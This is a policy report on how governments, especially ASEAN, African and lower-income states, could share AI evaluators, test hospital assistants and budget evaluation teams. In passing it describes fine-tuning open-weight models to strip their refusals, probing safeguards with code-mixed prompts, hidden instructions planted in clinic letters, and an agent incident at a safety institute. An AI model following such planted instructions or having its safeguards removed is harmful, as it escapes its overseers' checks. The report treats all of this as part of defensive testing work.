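ASEAN's leaders adopted their declaration in Kuala Lumpur on October 26, 2025. Their stated aim is to unlock AI's potential while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025). The bloc's digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, and the AI safety network's secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026).

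In a statement, Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, described the network as a platform for cooperation on capacity building, regulatory preparedness and safeguards, but he did not mention testing models. Capacity building could include training evaluators, but a declaration by heads of government does not by itself provide computing power or a right to demand a model from an American company. For now, the network is more useful to a Southeast Asian ministry as a place to meet other officials than as a source of test results.

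If members want shared tests, Singapore is the obvious place to run them, since it has led or co-led every published joint exercise of the Network of AI institutes. The other members would then risk supplying annotators for tests that another government runs, as Kenya does now. It could help to split the work, with a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur collecting members' requests and publishing the order in which Singapore will take them. This would make it harder for Singapore, which has the computers, to favour its own priorities.

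Testing in regional languages would be a sensible place for a shared evaluator to begin. Neither of the Network's multilingual exercises covered Thai, Vietnamese, Khmer or Burmese. ASEAN governments can find speakers of all four more easily than the British or American governments can.

### Plans for an African institute

African governments have much to gain from sharing an evaluator, because few could build a team alone. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) cites the Global Index on Responsible AI, which assessed 41 African countries and found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11. Only Kenya combined a government framework with government action and work by outside groups. The index's data ends in November 2023, so other countries may have started since.

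Segun and colleagues, most of whom work at African organisations, propose an African AI Safety Institute. It would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and devise policies to reduce them. It would also set up local teams to work on particular problems, such as the use of misinformation to manipulate public opinion, and help national regulators build their skills. Separately, they propose an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages.

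Starting with African models makes sense, since their developers are nearby and might give the institute full access. But it wouldn't help a health ministry whose AI assistant runs on an American model. Segun and colleagues want the institute to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models too, which would be difficult on a continent that hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. They don't give a budget, name a host country, or propose a legal power to make developers cooperate.

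Segun and colleagues suggest another way to get better terms from developers. The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, would hold an annual forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. Among other things, the forum would negotiate collectively with foreign technology companies for fair terms and stronger safeguards for African users. It could ask for test access in those negotiations, although Segun and colleagues don't go into that much detail.

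The African Union (AU) has taken some steps toward a shared evaluator. Its 2024 Continental AI Strategy calls for an annual conference on AI safety and security, and for an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security. The AU has since appointed an advisory group on that subject. Researchers have also called for a regional safety taskforce under the African AI Council, and in July 2026 Orembo argued for more African evidence. An advisory group or a conference can help governments agree on what to test, but they would still need an organisation to run the tests.

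A continental treaty body would take years to set up, as the African Medicines Agency did. A few willing governments could start much sooner by paying an existing university team to run tests, then invite others to join once the team had produced something useful. Southern Africa's joint drug reviews began in much the same way, with four countries.

### How much would states save?

Sharing an evaluator saves money on work that costs the same however many countries use the result. If one team finds that a model can break into a hospital-sized network, 20 health ministries can all use that finding without the team repeating the test for each of them.

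Suppose a shared evaluator costs $8 million a year for staff, secure computers and model use, and its members split this equally. Each member also spends $200,000 a year on tests in its own languages and on an official who works with the evaluator. These figures are invented.

| Members | Share of the common cost | Own costs | Total per member |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $8,000,000 | $200,000 | $8,200,000 |
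| 5 | $1,600,000 | $200,000 | $1,800,000 |
| 10 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 20 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| 55 | $145,000 | $200,000 | $345,000 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few partners. Five countries sharing an evaluator would each pay $6.4 million less than a country on its own, while growing from 20 members to 55 would save each one only about $255,000 more. On cost alone, countries have little reason to wait for a whole continent to agree.

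For comparison, the EU's €9.08 million tender comes to about €336,000 per state if split equally between 27 states. If all six contracts last three years, like FAR.AI's, that is about €112,000 per state per year. This excludes the AI Office's own staff and any spending on computing.

Some governments will prefer to pay nothing and read the published reports. That is good for safety, but the evaluator still needs enough paying members to survive. It could offer members-only benefits, such as a say in which models it tests next, confidential details and training places for their staff. Holding back the main findings would also attract members, but it would hurt the poorest countries.

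### Unequal members and host countries

Members that differ greatly in wealth are unlikely to pay equal shares. Suppose the richest of ten members pays half of the $8 million and the other nine split the rest, paying about $444,000 each. If the richest member left, each of the others would have to pay twice as much, about $889,000, so they might hesitate to order a test that would embarrass it or one of its companies.

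The members could reduce this risk by letting every country choose a few tests, however much it pays. They could also ask for several years' funding in advance, so that one government couldn't cause a crisis by withholding a single payment. A rich member might reasonably object to paying for half the work and choosing only a tenth of it. A compromise would be to give larger contributors more influence over most of the programme and reserve a small part of the budget for requests from poorer members.

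The host country will have influence too. It issues visas to the staff, can search or close the building, and its officials will meet the evaluators more often than officials from other member states will. If Kenya hosted an African institute, the other members would want to see the terms of Kenya's September 2026 declaration with Anthropic. Keeping copies of the tests and results in a second country would let the work continue if the host became hostile. Copies help less with a closed model, because the developer or its government can still end access. The United States ended access to Fable 5 for users worldwide in June, three days after its public release, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026).

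### Bargaining with developers

A group of countries should get better terms from a developer than any one of them could alone, but the Mythos episode suggests the gain may be modest. The EU is one of the world's richest markets, and it still waited until September. A group of poorer countries would have less leverage.

A shared evaluator might have more to offer developers than a national one. Several health ministries could buy an AI assistant together, on condition that their evaluator may test each new version before hospitals get it. A developer would find this more attractive than ten small contracts with different terms. But the ministries would have to be willing to give up the deal, which is difficult if hospitals already depend on the product.

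A region could also offer good language testing in return for direct access to the models and permission to publish. Developers and the larger institutes need speakers who can judge whether safeguards work in Hausa or Khmer, and a region can supply them in an organised way.

### Slow decisions and many languages

Regional bodies are usually slow because their members have to agree. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the AI Office got its enforcement powers only two years later. Even now, it must usually gather information and consult the member states before it evaluates a model. Developers release new models so often that a six-month process could easily produce a report on an outdated model.

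States could share an evaluator partly by separating testing from deciding how to respond. Members could agree once a year on which dangers matter most, then let the evaluators choose models and publish results without a vote. Each government would decide separately how to respond to the results. The EU has a good reason to decide centrally, because letting a company sell a model in one member state but not another would undermine the single market. Christoph also points to the EU's privacy law, which 27 national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly. ASEAN and the AU have no comparable central enforcer for AI, so a shared evaluator there would do better to inform national decisions than to wait for a common one.

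Sharing an evaluator doesn't remove the work that each extra language adds. Repeating the Network's agent exercise, with its 156 tasks and two models, in 25 African languages would produce 7,800 results. If two speakers of each language spent five minutes each on every result, the checking would take 1,300 hours, or 26 hours for each of the 50 speakers. That is manageable, but translating the tasks, adapting them to local institutions and finding reliable annotators would take much longer.

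A shared evaluator would also have to choose which languages to cover first. Segun and colleagues warn that commercial interest could favour a few African languages and create new hierarchies among them. The same could happen at a public institute if it started with the languages its largest contributors speak. Members could instead prioritise languages that patients already use with a deployed system, even those with few speakers, because the system's mistakes in those languages can already hurt someone.

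## What can a state test without special access to frontier models?

A health ministry can test how an AI assistant handles notes from the ministry's clinics without waiting for a shared evaluator or asking a developer for permission. It can buy access to a hosted model like any other customer, download an open-weight model, or examine a product that its hospitals already use. The ministry can assess many deployment risks this way, but it will learn much less about frontier risks.

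| Route | Whose cooperation does the tester need? | What can the tester learn? | What stays hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Nobody's, beyond an ordinary account | How the model answers customers, with its safeguards on | What it could do without safeguards, and why it answers as it does |
| Open-weight model | Nobody's | The same, plus its internals and its behaviour with safeguards removed | How closed models behave |
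| Product in use | The hospital or agency that holds the records | Errors and outcomes among real users | Harms that nobody recorded |

Testing through a public interface takes little technical skill. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to use Singapore's Moonshot software. The user enters an API key, picks a risk such as data disclosure, chooses how many prompts to send, and gets a grade from A to E. In the example, GPT-4o judges the answers, so the grade's reliability depends on how well GPT-4o marks them.

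The ministry can also try to get round a model's safeguards with prompts in the mixture of Kiswahili and English that its patients write, a test a foreign institute may never attempt. But it can't test a model before release, so any warning comes after customers have the model. It also can't inspect a closed model's internals or find out what the model could do if it didn't refuse, so it needs evidence on dangerous capabilities from someone with deeper access.

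### Why open-weight models help poorer states test

Downloading a model removes several of these limits. The ministry's technicians can train the model to stop refusing requests, then measure the capabilities its refusals hid. They can also repeat a test on the same model a year later, and use real patient notes without sending them to a company abroad.

Open weights even allow a small amount of frontier testing. A ministry could have a downloadable model attack a copy of its own patient register. If the model got in, the ministry would know that any criminal with suitable hardware could try the same thing. That result would be more useful than one from a fictional British company's network. The copy would need to be strictly isolated, given what happened when UK AISI's agents had open internet access.

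An essay from Brookings, an American think tank, warns that open models help African researchers less than one might hope. In a survey it cites of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, only 1% had a graphics processor on site and 4% paid for one in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free cloud services with awkward limits. The essay draws on sources up to early 2025. It counts models behind a company's interface as "open-access", so some of its complaints, such as developers' scepticism when African researchers ask for access, don't apply to models that anyone can download.

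A team with one modest machine may still have to run a smaller or compressed version of a model, which can give different answers from the full one. Testing that version is acceptable if the hospitals will run it too, but it would be a mistake to treat the results as evidence about the full model or about a closed model with similar benchmark scores.

I still expect open-weight models to help a poor country's testing more than anything else in the table above, provided the country has at least one university laboratory able to run them.

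### Testing the hospital assistant

In January 2026, Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published a voluntary guide called *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. The guide starts with output testing, which examines only the product's outputs. A ministry could adapt this method to the assistant as follows.

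1. Define the use and its harms. IMDA's own example is a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on triage. It might leave out a condition, invent one, or steer some groups of patients towards less care. IMDA suggests that data leaks and malicious prompts could matter less here, because only staff use the chatbot. That reasoning fails if the assistant reads letters from outside clinics, which may contain hidden instructions.

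2. Build local cases. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with experts helping to write them. The ministry would do well to make two collections. A random sample of, say, 300 recent notes, with names removed, would show how often the assistant fails in ordinary work. Another 100 cases could be deliberately hard, such as a child's dose that depends on weight, or a drug the clinic doesn't stock. The ministry should score the two collections separately, because adding hard cases to the random sample would distort the failure rate.

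3. Set the pass mark before anyone sees a result, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the product. Some failures should be disqualifying, such as a tenfold overdose. For the rest, a sensible standard is how well staff do without the assistant. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses across 1,600 provocative prompts. A 95% mark for doses would allow one wrong dose in 20.

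4. Run the cases on the finished product, with the settings that staff will have. A trial with 20 cases can catch faults in the test itself. The testers should record the date, the model's name and the settings, and repeat the cases, because the same question can get different answers. If they can't afford to repeat everything, IMDA suggests repeating a targeted subset, such as prompts with borderline answers.

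5. Have local experts score the answers. For long answers, IMDA recommends splitting the text into separate claims. Suppose a good summary of a patient's history needs ten facts, and the assistant makes eight claims, seven of which are correct and among the ten. Its precision is 7/8, or 88%, and its completeness is 7/10, or 70%. Two clinicians should mark each answer separately and note how serious each error is, since a missing allergy matters more than a wrong appointment date. AI judges can help with volume once they agree with the clinicians on a sample, which they often failed to do in Kiswahili in the Network's joint exercise.

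6. Retest after updates. IMDA advises repeating the same tests after a significant change to the model, its instructions or the systems connected to it, and using a smaller set for scheduled reviews. Complaints from nurses and doctors can supply new cases. The ministry should keep some cases secret, because a supplier that had seen them all could tune the product to pass.

Black-box testing can miss a fault that still produces a right answer. The assistant might give the correct dose after retrieving the wrong page of the national drug guidelines, then get the next patient's dose wrong. To find such a fault, testers have to check what the product retrieved, and they will usually need the supplier's help.

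### How much do 300 clean results prove?

Suppose the assistant handles all 300 randomly chosen notes correctly. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The ministry can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A hospital group that asked for 5,000 dose suggestions a week could still get about 50 wrong ones.

If none of the tests fail, dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of the limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and a single failure among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

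The tests must also be representative and independent. Running 50 notes six times each produces 300 results, but they provide little evidence of how a model handles notes unlike those 50. Results from a sample taken at the capital's teaching hospital may be of little use in predicting performance in rural clinics.

Even specialists get the required number of prompts wrong. A footnote in IMDA's guide gives roughly 10,000 prompts as enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but that would take about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only about 63%.

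### Why an accurate assistant can give mostly false alarms

The screening assistant in the earlier example had 90% sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) and 90% specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), yet most of its flags in the village were wrong. Counting 1,000 people in each place shows why:

| | Specialist clinic, 20% ill | Village, 2% ill |
|---|---:|---:|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
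| Ill people flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 98 |
| All people flagged | 260 | 116 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 16% |

Specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98% for even half of the village's flags to be right. A supplier that tested its product only in specialist clinics could report its accuracy honestly and still mislead a rural buyer.

A random local sample would include too few people with the disease to measure sensitivity well. Among 300 villagers, only about six would have it. If the assistant found all six, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 61%, because a tool with that sensitivity would find all six about one time in 20. The ministry should measure sensitivity on a larger group of patients already known to have the disease, and use the village sample to count false alarms.

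### What auditors found in systems already in use

Rare events caused the same trouble in a national system that scores children's risk of harm. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of the system by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. An unnamed Latin American country used the system to score 3.9 million children from 280 variables, and sent local offices monthly lists of those at highest risk.

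The model's headline figure was an "area under the curve" of 0.94. Given one child who was later separated from their family and one who wasn't, the model gives the first child the higher score 94% of the time. At the threshold that triggered alerts, however, it caught 73% of separations. Separations affected about three children in 1,000, and the system flagged the 5% of children with the highest scores. These figures imply about 50 alerts per 1,000 children, of which roughly two would be followed by a separation.

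An alert wasn't necessarily wrong if no separation followed, because many abused children never enter the programmes that involve separation. The developers wanted to find children whose rights were at risk, but they trained the model to predict separation because that was the outcome it predicted best. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data contained none. The developers left out indigenous status, but the model still gave indigenous children higher scores, presumably because other variables carried the same information.

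Eticas delivered its report in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned it never released it, so outsiders can't check these findings or find out whether anyone fixed the model.

**Robot Laura**, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate, is better documented. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. Eticas examined 2,874 records from one hospital for the Inter-American Development Bank, which published the audit. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the alerts for men were correct, but only 39% of those for women. Part of that gap may come from the effect shown in the table above, since women in the records died less often than men. But the model also missed relatively more cases among younger women than the audit's limits allowed, and a lower death rate wouldn't explain that. Eticas recommended warning staff that the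 system underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39.

Neither system is a chatbot, and Eticas needed no access to a frontier model. It did need patient or government records, which a system's operators can refuse to share. Such a refusal prevented Amnesty International from completing an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana. But a health ministry auditing its own hospitals can order them to supply the records.

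Published audits of this kind are rare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for independent audits and assessments of systems in use in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. They counted fewer than 20 published in the past decade, and found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African projects, but that study also counted benchmarks and datasets.

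Galdon Clavell and Magaard report four recurring faults: models that predict a convenient substitute for the real harm, accuracy claims that fail when the event is rare, scores for groups missing from the training data, and bias that remains after details such as ethnicity are removed. All four are plausible, and a ministry should check for each. But "recurring" is a strong word for the evidence, because in their own summary of the cases, all four appear only under the unreleased child-welfare audit.

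They also have a stake in the argument. Eticas sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors, so both would benefit if audits became compulsory. They mistakenly call the International AI Safety Report the first report of the Network, though their own bibliography lists the British government's science and technology department as its publisher. This weakens their case that the Network neglects systems in use, which relies on that report, but it doesn't affect their count of audits.

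### Trials in Nairobi and Singapore

The best-known test of a language model in African clinics took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checked clinicians' notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes, leaving the decision to them.

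The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if clinicians without the tool had made 30 diagnostic errors in 100 visits, those with it would have made about 25. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards.

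OpenAI sells the model and also helped to evaluate it, as Penda's partner in the work and through staff who co-wrote the paper. The reviewers worked from written records, so care could look better than it was if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes. Still, the study tested the model's use with thousands of real local patients, and no system card contains such a test. A ministry could run a similar comparison without OpenAI, on whichever current model its hospitals plan to use.

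Singapore has tried application testing with a wider range of products. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, including a health chatbot. Another application summarised medical reports. The foundation and IMDA launched the pilot in February 2025 and published the findings that May, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*, so useful tests can be done in months.

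One participant was CheckMate, a volunteer-run service in Singapore that checks suspected scams sent over WhatsApp. Its testers began with public sets of attacks, then wrote 386 prompts by hand to imitate the tricks its users might encounter. IMDA reports that these tailored tests were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service. According to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, the pilot showed that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

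About half of the organisations were based in Singapore, and the others came from places such as Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. None came from a poor country. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can test finished products, but weaker evidence that a ministry with two technical staff could do it without hiring help.

A poorer state might find an earlier Singaporean exercise easier to copy. In late 2024 IMDA worked with institutes from nine Asian countries, including India, Indonesia and Vietnam, to look for cultural bias in language models. Local specialists first wrote down how stereotypes appear in their country, then tested models in their own languages. They found bias in the models' answers to everyday questions as well as to prompts meant to provoke it.

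### Asking for the supplier's test records

The ministry can learn more from local tests when it knows what the supplier has already tested. If the supplier reports few dosing errors on English notes and will share its test cases, the ministry can translate some of them and see how much worse the assistant does in Kiswahili.

Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, explains that AI laws like Vietnam's, in force since March 1, 2026, attach duties such as documentation and testing to riskier systems. Vietnam's law also requires a foreign provider of a high-risk system to keep a contact point in the country, which gives the government someone to ask about the system. If the system needs certification before use, the provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

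A foreign company might still ignore a Vietnamese regulator, so Kashyap suggests putting pressure on the hospital or bank that chose the product. Under this proposal, which goes further than the duties described above, governments would require these institutions to get the supplier's test documents and run their own checks. A health ministry elsewhere could do much of this without an AI law, by making the records a condition of a hospital's licence or public funding.

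The file should cover what the model is for, where it fails and which tests support those claims. Kashyap points to a documentation template in the EU's voluntary code that institutions can borrow, and recommends contracts that require notice of updates, prompt reports of incidents and cooperation with inspectors. The hospital should also have the right to suspend the product. If the supplier refuses to share its records, the hospital has to test more, use the product for fewer tasks, or go without it, even though the refusal doesn't prove the product is unsafe.

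Vietnam's approach has hardly had time to work. Health, education and finance systems that were already in use have 18 months, until September 2027, to comply. Two days before the law took effect, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium.

Singapore has chosen a voluntary label. In June 2026 the government was planning a "nutrition label" for AI apps (Goh, 2026, *Singapore taking first steps on 'nutrition label' for AI apps*), and in July it issued IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*. The guidelines ask chatbot providers to publish a plain-language "info card" that explains what the chatbot can be used for, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data and how to report a problem. A vague promise to take safety seriously does not satisfy the guidelines.

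Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and several large Singaporean organisations have said they intend to use the guidelines as a reference over the following year, which is a weaker commitment than publishing an info card. When asked in parliament about compulsory disclosure for sensitive uses such as healthcare, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) called the guidelines a voluntary baseline and said it would consider further factors, including the kind of harm and how well existing measures work.

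A card could help a patient decide whether to trust a public health chatbot, but it needn't contain any test scores. The guidelines also leave out chatbots used only by an organisation's own staff, so they wouldn't cover the hospital assistant.

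## What would a minimal national evaluation team cost?

A health ministry could hire a firm to test an AI assistant used in its hospitals once, but suppliers update their products and hospitals buy new ones, so the work soon needs permanent staff. Under this section's assumptions about pay and prices, a desk for reading foreign reports would cost about $200,000 a year, a team that tests applications about $650,000, and a team able to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities about $8 million. Salaries are the largest cost in all three.

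### What existing institutes spend

Governments announce some budgets as yearly sums and others as totals for several years, so the headline figures are easy to misread.

| Institute | Announced sum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| United Kingdom, current budget | £66 million | One financial year | £66 million |
| United Kingdom, 2025 Spending Review | £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million |
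| United States, approved | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| United States, proposed in a House bill | $120 million | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years | C$10 million |

UK AISI says it has a budget of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. These figures are probably some months old, because they come from a page where the institute is still listed under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Computer Weekly reported that the government decided to disband that department in July 2026.

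The UK government lists the £240 million among its research allocations. It is part of a £2 billion settlement for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The settlement covers four years, according to Wired-Gov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), and the institute may not spend its share evenly from year to year.

In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This is probably a total for several years, since the same announcement lists a different item as £10 million "per year". It is worth about $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the same exchange rate, the British institute's yearly budget is about $89 million, roughly nine times the American ceiling.

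Dividing UK AISI's £66 million budget by 100 technical employees gives up to £660,000 each. Their salaries are far lower, because the budget also covers policy staff, operations and testing. But the figure leaves out the institute's priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, which its own budget could hardly have paid for.

The statement accompanying the 2026 US budget, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside at least $55 million for AI research at NIST, including "up to $10,000,000" for the centre now called CAISSI. In June a House committee backed a bill that would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million in an amendment he later withdrew. He acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*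 (2026).

An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money. It had not settled the 2027 budget by late November, and temporary funding runs out on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

The American centre has problems besides money. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the "tiny" centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A foreign ministry cannot use test results that the centre does not share, however large the centre's budget is.

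### Salaries

Pay is the hardest cost to predict. All Tech Is Human reports that AI companies pay substantially more than government institutes, and that the institutes have tried joint appointments with universities, sabbaticals from industry and rotating fellowships. Joint appointments look the most practical for a poor country. The ministry pays half a salary, the specialist keeps a university career, and the team can draw on the university's students and computers.

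The number of specialists needed is also uncertain, even in Washington. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the American centre could hire, then withdrew it because the right number was unclear.

### Model usage

Developers usually charge for each token a model reads or writes. A team can estimate its bill with one formula:

**Usage cost = items × repeats × models × cost per run**

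A run is one attempt at one item, and each translation of a question counts as a separate item. Suppose a team gives each of 400 patient notes to two models, three times per model, at five cents per run. The 2,400 runs would cost $120.

Testing agents costs far more because they may work for hours on one task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Britain's hardest cyber test cost $168. At that price, 100 tasks with ten attempts each on four models would cost $672,000. This is a high estimate for a mixed set, since most agent tasks are much shorter. But the total bill depends on the average cost per run, which a few very long runs can push well above the median.

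Adan and colleagues, citing earlier research, describe two extra costs for poorer countries. Speakers of languages with little digital text pay more for the same useful output, largely because models break their words into more tokens. Providers also charge in US dollars. If the local currency loses 20% of its value against the dollar, the bill in local currency rises by 25%, possibly after parliament has set the budget.

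Free credits from developers can cover some of this, and rich countries use them too. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab is to receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will look for biological threats, so the credits create no obvious conflict of interest. But an evaluator that depended on credits from a company it was testing would find it harder to report a bad result. A small team's usage bill is low enough that the ministry should pay it itself.

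### Annotators

People who speak the patients' languages still have to check the answers, and their time follows a similar formula:

**Annotation hours = items × languages × annotators × minutes per item ÷ 60**

Annotating 2,000 items in each of three languages takes 600 hours if two annotators spend three minutes each on every item. At an assumed $15 an hour, that costs $9,000.

The formula allows for only one answer to each item, so a team can easily budget too little. If the team compares two models and asks each one every question three times, it gets six answers per item, and the 600 hours become 3,600.

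For an ordinary chatbot, marking the answers costs much more than running the model. An answer that costs five cents to produce costs $1.50 to mark, because two annotators spend a combined six minutes on it. A reliable AI judge could therefore save far more than a cheaper model would.

### Hardware and legal support

A team that tests open-weight models, or that can't send patient records abroad, needs to own graphics processors or rent them somewhere secure. Brookings cites a report that one Nvidia A100, an older AI processor, cost 22% of GDP per person in South Africa, 69% in Senegal and 75% in Kenya.

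Those percentages look much too low. Kenya's GDP per person is around $2,000, and new A100s have typically sold for $10,000 or more, so even at $10,000 one would cost about five times GDP per person, not 75% of it. The report may have used the price of a cheaper card. The hardware is still far less affordable for a Kenyan researcher than for a German one, as the report says, but the 75% figure is too unreliable to use in a budget.

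The comparison with personal income also matters less for a ministry than for a student. A ministry that buys a $10,000 processor and uses it for four years spends $2,500 a year, a small fraction of one specialist's salary. Housing the processor may be more trouble than buying it. Brookings reports an average of 87 power cuts a year in sub-Saharan African countries, so the team would need backup power as well as cooling and locks.

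Renting avoids those problems. Buying becomes cheaper once the hours of use exceed the purchase price divided by the hourly rent. Brookings equates $1,000 a month of cloud time with about two hours a day on an old A100, or roughly $17 an hour. At that price, a $10,000 processor would pay for itself after about 590 hours, but if the team could rent one for $2 an hour, it would take 5,000 hours. The Brookings price seems high for a single processor and may be for a server with several. A ministry should get current quotes before choosing, because the break-even point differs so much between those two prices.

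A new team running dangerous tests would need a locked room, and would also have to pay from the start for the tight internet controls and live monitoring that UK AISI added after its 2026 incident.

The team also needs a lawyer to negotiate confidentiality terms with suppliers, read the developer's conditions before anyone tries to break a model's safeguards, and make sure testers are allowed to use patient notes. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who probe models risk losing their access or receiving legal threats. A part-time lawyer is enough for a team that only reads reports, but a team that attacks commercial products needs one it can reach the same day.

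### Three sizes of team

The costs below are illustrative and are for a lower-middle-income country, assuming that a technical specialist costs the government $60,000 a year, a full-time lawyer $40,000 and other professional staff $35,000 each. For the frontier team, the assumed costs are $180,000 for a specialist, because such people could work for an AI company instead, and $60,000 for each other staff member.

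| Yearly cost | Reading desk | Application team | Frontier team |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical staff | $120,000 (2 people) | $360,000 (6) | $4,500,000 (25) |
| Other staff | $35,000 (1) | $70,000 (2) | $600,000 (10) |
| Legal support | $20,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Model usage | $2,000 | $2,000 | $670,000 |
| Annotators and outside experts | $0 | $80,000 | $300,000 |
| Secure computing | $8,000 | $60,000 | $1,500,000 |
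| Travel and training | $15,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| **Total** | **$200,000** | **$652,000** | **$7,970,000** |

**The reading desk** advises every ministry. It can work out whether a foreign result applies to a local hospital, write questions for a supplier and draft contract terms. After a cyber test like the British one in December, it can tell hospitals which repairs are urgent. It can't measure anything itself beyond trying a few prompts, so if nobody has tested a product in Kiswahili, it can only point that out.

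Salaries and legal support make up 88% of the desk's budget. A government could save $60,000 by hiring one specialist instead of two, but the work would stop whenever that person resigned, and nobody would check their interpretation of a report. The desk also depends on other governments continuing to publish. If more institutes stopped, as the American one has, its staff would have little to read except system cards.

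**The application team** can use local evidence to recommend that a ministry approve a product, reject it or limit how staff use it. The budget covers six products a year, with 400 cases per product in each of three languages. The team runs every case three times and repeats the whole test once after an update, producing 43,200 answers. At five cents each, the answers cost $2,160. Having two annotators review each answer takes 4,320 hours and costs $64,800, which leaves about $15,000 for writing and translating cases.

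Staff are still the largest expense, at 72% of the total including the lawyer. The total would pass $1 million if specialists cost twice the assumed $60,000, but would rise by only 3% if the models cost ten times as much. A finance ministry should therefore check the salary estimates much more carefully than the token prices.

**The frontier team** can measure what an open-weight model is able to do once someone removes its safeguards. It could warn the government that a new downloadable model can break into a typical local network, or advise the electricity company to disconnect a vulnerable system. With a developer's cooperation, it could do the same for closed models before release, but it couldn't stop the release.

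The $8 million estimate may be optimistic. It works out to about $320,000 per technical employee, compared with up to $890,000 at UK AISI. At that upper rate, 25 specialists would cost about $22 million. UK AISI does more than test models, so its rate is probably too high for this team, and the true cost probably lies between the two figures. The usage cost in the table covers 100 long tasks at the December price, and newer models may need more or less computing to finish them.

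### When does more money stop helping?

Spending more on application testing makes its results more certain. If a test on 3,000 random notes finds no failures, it can rule out a failure rate above about 0.1%, compared with about 1% for a test on 300. Two annotators could mark 3,000 answers in 300 hours, for $4,500. Nearly all hospital purchases are large enough to justify this expense, though the team has to find 3,000 representative notes.

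A frontier team reaches the limit of what it can learn much sooner if it has only the public version of a closed model. Suppose the model completes about half of the team's cyber tasks. With 100 attempts, the standard error of that estimate (a measure of how far chance could move it) is about five percentage points. Another 300 attempts at $168 each would cost $50,400 and halve the error, but the team would only have a more precise measurement of the model with its safeguards on.

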